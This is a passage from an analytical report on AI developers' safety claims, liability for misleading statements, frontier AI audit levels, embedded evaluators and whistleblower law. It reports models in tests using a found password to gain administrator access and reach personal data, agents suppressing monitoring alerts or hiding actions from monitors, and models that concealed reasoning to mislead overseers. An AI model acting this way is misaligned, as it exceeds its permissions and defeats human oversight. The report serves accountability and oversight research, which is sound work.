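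Anthropic was more specific about its own models' misbehaviour during tests, which helps protect it from the charge that it described a past event as only a possibility. It disclosed that four models had gained access to real outside systems in sessions lasting about 10 to 34 hours. One early model used a password it had found to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Anthropic attributed the access to an outside partner's configuration error, which left the models online although they had been told they were offline. It said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.

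In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain. Those incidents may have included OpenAI's. Anthropic's conclusion is compatible with the configuration error account, because the error explains how the models got online but not everything they did there.

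*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints criticisms by Encode's Nathan Calvin, who says Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best explained by the misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. If Calvin is right, investors' lawyers would want to know whether Anthropic changed its view of the incidents or only its description of them.

Although some readers found the prospectus alarming, thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* argues that Anthropic plays down the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, has put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%. But a lawsuit over leaving out such an estimate would probably fail, because it is one employee's opinion, and both he and Amodei have warned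 about the danger in public, so investors already had the information.

Investors might reasonably ask how Amodei's call to slow down fits Anthropic's business plan. According to Wang and Soni, the prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier, and Anthropic released a new model ten days after his essay. The essay was about the whole industry, though, and thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone. The two documents are consistent, but a customer who saw only the essay could easily expect more restraint than the company had promised its shareholders.

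### Whether lawsuits punish honesty

The companies reported many of these problems themselves, and officials are now using the reports against them. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own count of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents. It also cites the company's October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report on how more capable models are harder to supervise. In September, OpenAI had adopted a policy of disclosing such incidents even when their importance was uncertain, according to 24 часа's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*. A cautious lawyer who read the complaint might advise the next company to drop any such policy, investigate less and publish nothing.

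Deception law punishes the earlier assurance, and disclosure limits the damage. Suppose Tamarisk announces in March that its agents cannot leave their test environment, and learns in May that one has. If it corrects the statement in May, the mistake has lasted two months, and the statement may still be a violation if the company had no good evidence for it in March. If it repeats the assurance until November, it has spent six months telling customers something it knew was false, which raises both the penalties and the chance of a fraud case.

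Staying silent is also risky, because someone else may disclose the facts first. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to Infobae, a federal task force that Ferguson co-chairs has since told AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, so a company that stays silent about one may now also be disregarding that instruction.

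This reply works less well for the other half of California's case, the public nuisance claim. That claim is about unsafe testing itself, so every incident OpenAI reports adds to the evidence against the company, however honest its public statements were.

Aviation regulators have partly solved the same problem. An American pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the violation still goes on record. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. AI regulators could offer similar protection to a developer that promptly reports a model's escape from a test. The developer would remain fully liable for any earlier assurance to customers that such an escape was impossible.

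## Auditors and employees as checks on developers' statements

OpenAI's agents left traces on Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could report the July attack before OpenAI did. Most claims about a model leave no such evidence outside the company. An outsider who wants to compare a claim with the private record has four main routes:

| Route | What it can reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading system cards, filings and launch posts side by side | Contradictions between published statements | The company chose what to publish |
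| Testing the public model | What customers can get from it | Safeguards hide some abilities, and unreleased models are out of reach |
| An auditor or evaluator with inside access | Unpublished test results, internal models and decisions | The agreed scope of the work |
| An employee who speaks up | Problems that no outsider knew to ask about | One person's view, and the risk of losing a job |

Anyone can use the first two routes, but neither would have revealed that Anthropic's August Risk Report understated how much the company's research had sped up. METR could report this only because it had also read the unpublished version.

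### What an audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such comparisons routine. An auditor would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate the developer's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

An audit of compliance alone would cover only the second job. Suppose Tamarisk, the fictional company, promises in its framework to hire hackers to test its defences every year, and tells customers that nobody has ever broken in. A compliance auditor would check whether the yearly test took place. An auditor who also verified claims would ask for the company's record of break-ins.

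The proposal covers claims about four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harm that arises from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. It would not cover a claim about a model's programming skill unless the claim related to one of these risks.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might approve the public chatbot while staff use a riskier model that customers never see. The company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might carry them out once other software breaks the job into small steps. Defending the public service well does little good if thieves can copy the model's files from a poorly defended server. One of the two models behind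 the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so an audit of OpenAI's public products alone would have missed it.

### What each level of assurance would support

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much a reader can trust an audit. At the lowest level, the auditor works mainly through an API, which lets outside software use a model.

| Level | Auditor's time and access | What a reader could believe | What the audit could still miss |
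|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; API tests, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Standard tests found no glaring problem in one system | Abilities that need better elicitation, and anything the company conceals |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; some of the model's internal workings, decision records, interviews across departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, and a careful cover-up |
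| AAL-3 (high) | Years; full access to models and records, continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed major training runs, and most corner-cutting would have come to light | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several teams | The claim holds even if the company is trying to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

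Tamarisk's false assurance to a government tester shows how the first two levels differ. The company said its release version could complete none of twelve simulated attacks, a day after its own test had shown five successes. An AAL-1 auditor who tried similar attacks would probably see some succeed and conclude that the statement was wrong, but might not discover that Tamarisk knew it was wrong. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the company's tests and read the records behind the release decision, where the five successes should appear. If Tamarisk had deleted them, the auditor could easily miss the deception, because AAL-2 auditors assume that the company isn't actively hiding information.

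This difference matters in a securities fraud case, which depends partly on what the company knew.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible, though they think heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits above AAL-2 several million dollars a year. For a developer just over SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue.

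The price of an audit is therefore a weak objection for the biggest companies. A stronger objection is that an audit goes out of date as soon as the company changes its models. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. A developer could then no longer advertise an outdated audit, provided that customers could see that its findings had lapsed.

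Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models and could expect more work if audits became standard. That is a reason to examine their estimates of what audits can achieve, though the proposal openly describes what the cheaper audits would miss.

### The access evaluators get now

At the start of 2026, few outside evaluators had even the access that AAL-2 requires. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get "black-box" access, which lets them send prompts and read answers but not see inside the model. The technical information they receive is limited and often impossible to verify. They also tend to get days rather than weeks to test a model. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet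 4.5 before its release.

With "grey-box" access, evaluators can see some of a model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question immediately with a single letter, and picks the dangerous option about once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only the answers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that option at least once, while one who sees the probabilities could read the 0.1% from a single attempt.

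"White-box" access means full access to a model, including the ability to retrain it. An evaluator can then check whether a little extra training brings out an ability the model seemed to lack, which makes it much easier to test a claim that the model can't do something.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving outside evaluators more access when the stakes are higher. They suggest that black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. A model with a significant jump in ability might call for grey-box access and substantial information, and white-box access might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluators' results. They believe these three levels correspond to the standards in the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. The Commission could use the levels to define "appropriate",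 but it isn't bound by them.

Evaluators need information about how a company tested its model as much as they need access to the model. An evaluator who doesn't know the token budget, the number of attempts or the safeguards behind a company's score can't answer the five questions for comparing two statements. For that comparison, one page honestly describing the test conditions could be more useful than another week with the model.

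Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often agree to outside tests that no law requires. This is weak evidence, because most of those tests gave the evaluators only limited access. A company that welcomes a week of black-box testing may still have good reasons to refuse white-box access.

### Audit rules in Illinois, California and Washington

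Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Like California's SB 53, the law centres on published safety frameworks, so auditors would naturally compare what a developer does with what it promised in its framework. Such an audit would probably have tested OpenAI's reading of its own rules in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, but it would have done little to check a benchmark score in a launch table. How much the audits help outsiders will depend on how much of each one becomes public.

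California passed two laws in September 2026 that prepare for AI audits. According to the Governor of California, AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess systems and models for safety and risk. Ramos reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the governor's office called these the first such standards in the country.

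Both laws are mainly about AI systems, not advertising. But an auditor hired to check compliance with all of state law would have a reason to examine some public claims, because state law includes SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Customers will be able to identify the auditor from the registry, but they would still need the auditor's findings to judge a particular claim.

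On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four steps: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board to oversee both. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work properly, and reports to the committee.

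An auditor could complete that job without reading any advertisements. If Tamarisk's monitors worked well but its chief executive exaggerated what they could catch, the auditor could truthfully give the monitors a good report. The directors could spot the exaggeration by comparing the report with the advertisement, but customers would have only the advertisement unless the company published the report.

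California's recommendations of 18 November would go further by making independent testing mandatory. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. The recommendations also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, so that developers could not shop around for a lenient one. A proposed surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge would raise the price of each audit, so it makes more sense for compulsory audits than for voluntary ones.

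Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said on 23 November his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

For three weeks in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, each had a researcher inside OpenAI studying the company's system for monitoring its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI's own devices, and found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

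OpenAI received a 61-page report from METR and Redwood, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive details, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this. They found the weaknesses only because they could see the code, so someone who read OpenAI's assurances about its monitoring before the review could not have known about them.

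On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic had already begun giving METR internal data for a study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. METR published the study in November.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

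- Apollo Research is to place six people inside the company for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, during training, testing and internal use.
- METR will run two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its results).
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
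- Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will analyse them during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's review is the closest of these to a check on public claims. If OpenAI reports in a system card that a model rarely deceives people, that claim is reliable only if its tests can catch deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the team's work will include examining how well the tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a good score.

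Critics say the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the evaluators' teams and choose which staff they speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

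Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. But he too finds that the scheme doesn't meet the September pledge, and notes that OpenAI linked it to the weaker White House Accord instead. His finding seems right. OpenAI describes the evaluators as having "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data, but employees can usually also ask colleagues questions in person.

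OpenAI's control over whom Apollo interviews is a more serious restriction than the short visits. Apollo's four months would fit an AAL-2 audit, but an auditor who meets only the staff OpenAI selects is less likely to hear that a team skipped a test. One term improves on the summer pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let the group publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If Apollo discloses that it never saw a certain system, readers will at least know not to be reassured when it reports no problems there.

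### Who pays, who is qualified and what could leak

An auditor who depends on a developer for money or access has a reason to judge it leniently. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies so that they are invited back. Financial auditors have had the same problem for decades. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

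Several measures could make auditors less dependent on developers. California could assign the auditors itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rest on tests run by the companies or by firms they select. Brundage and colleagues would require cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers and, at AAL-3, funding from someone other than the audited company.

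Some people will distrust evaluators even if they are independent of the companies. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted and funded work on AI risk. Evaluators might be tempted to find danger if their donors fear AI, or to overlook it if a developer pays them. It would help to use several evaluators with different backers and to publish enough of the evidence for others to check.

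The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve quickly. Three researchers spent six days on site investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Yearly audits of every large developer will need many more people than this prominent case got. Licensing could make the shortage worse at first by excluding weak auditors before better ones have been trained. But if the state accepted anyone who applied, companies could buy an official-looking approval that meant little.

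Companies also have real secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with grey-box access might infer details of a model's design from its probabilities. An evaluator given a version without safeguards could misuse it, and one who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. Reuters has reported that AI companies fear such leaks to rivals. The FTC's interest in METR may make them more cautious, since a company might tell an evaluator less if a regulator could later demand the notes.

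Other industries manage similar risks with supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and limits on what each auditor can see. The summer pilot at OpenAI used several of these precautions and still found serious flaws, so the need for secrecy is a poor reason to refuse all inside access. It does justify withholding instructions for evading a monitor, but not hiding the fact that the company removed something from the report, since knowing this would help readers a great deal and attackers very little.

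### What employees may report

An employee may come across a contradiction during ordinary work, whereas an auditor sees only what the company agrees to show. For example, a safety tester might notice that a published report describes a model as weak at hacking while a confidential summary sent to the state describes it as dangerous.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Nor may it punish them for reporting to the same people that it has broken SB 53, if they have reasonable cause to believe so. Since the law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a tester whose results contradict the developer's public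 statements about that risk could report the contradiction as a suspected violation.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests, according to the text from the California Legislature. The exemption makes it safer to come forward, but the public may never hear of a report unless the attorney general acts on it.

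SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrower than the Governor of California (2025) suggested when he signed the law and described it as protecting people who disclose "significant health and safety risks". It does not cover a salesperson who learns that a safety claim is false, although California's general whistleblower law may protect any employee who reports a suspected crime or violation to the authorities. SB 53 also leaves out contractors and former employees, whom the November recommendations would add.

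The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects more people, including contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. They can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities, and the AI Office has a confidential online channel. They need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true, but don't lose protection if they turn out to be wrong. The directive also covers breaches of EU consumer law, so it can protect someone who reports a misleading advertisement unrelated to catastrophic risk.

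The directive also protects people who go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time (normally three months), if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. SB 53 does not list journalists among the people an employee may safely tell. Most of the people who build models at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, so the stronger European protection will probably cover few of them.

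### The staff warnings of November 2026

In November, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI believed some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Axios cited more than two dozen sources. The sources described models that concealed how they reached their answers, or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. They said the models were difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some insiders wanted new training to stop, and employees feared that their leaders would put profit ahead of safety.

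In their reported replies, neither company disputed the description of the models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The quoted remark supports part of the warning because it implies that an unreleased model can be dangerous.

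The report does not show that either company lied. The warnings were about unreleased models, while most public safety claims are about models that customers can use. Both companies had also disclosed related problems. OpenAI had reported that its monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate mistakes in one test, and Anthropic had published how often Mythos 5.2 seemed to recognise that it was being tested. But the sources said that control had sometimes failed altogether, which readers of those disclosures might not have expected.

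Two dozen sources make it unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the story, but the sources may not be independent. Ten of them could have heard about the same alarming test at the same meeting. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to call a journalist, so the number of sources does not show how common the worry is. Because the account doesn't identify the models, tests or safeguards, an outsider cannot use it to prove that a particular public statement was false.

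The sources who spoke to Axios had good reason to stay anonymous, because American law offers little protection to people who talk to the press. Their account is most useful as a guide to what someone with inside access should look for. Apollo's team at OpenAI plans to study whether monitors could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its developers, so the team's public report may confirm or contradict part of the sources' account.
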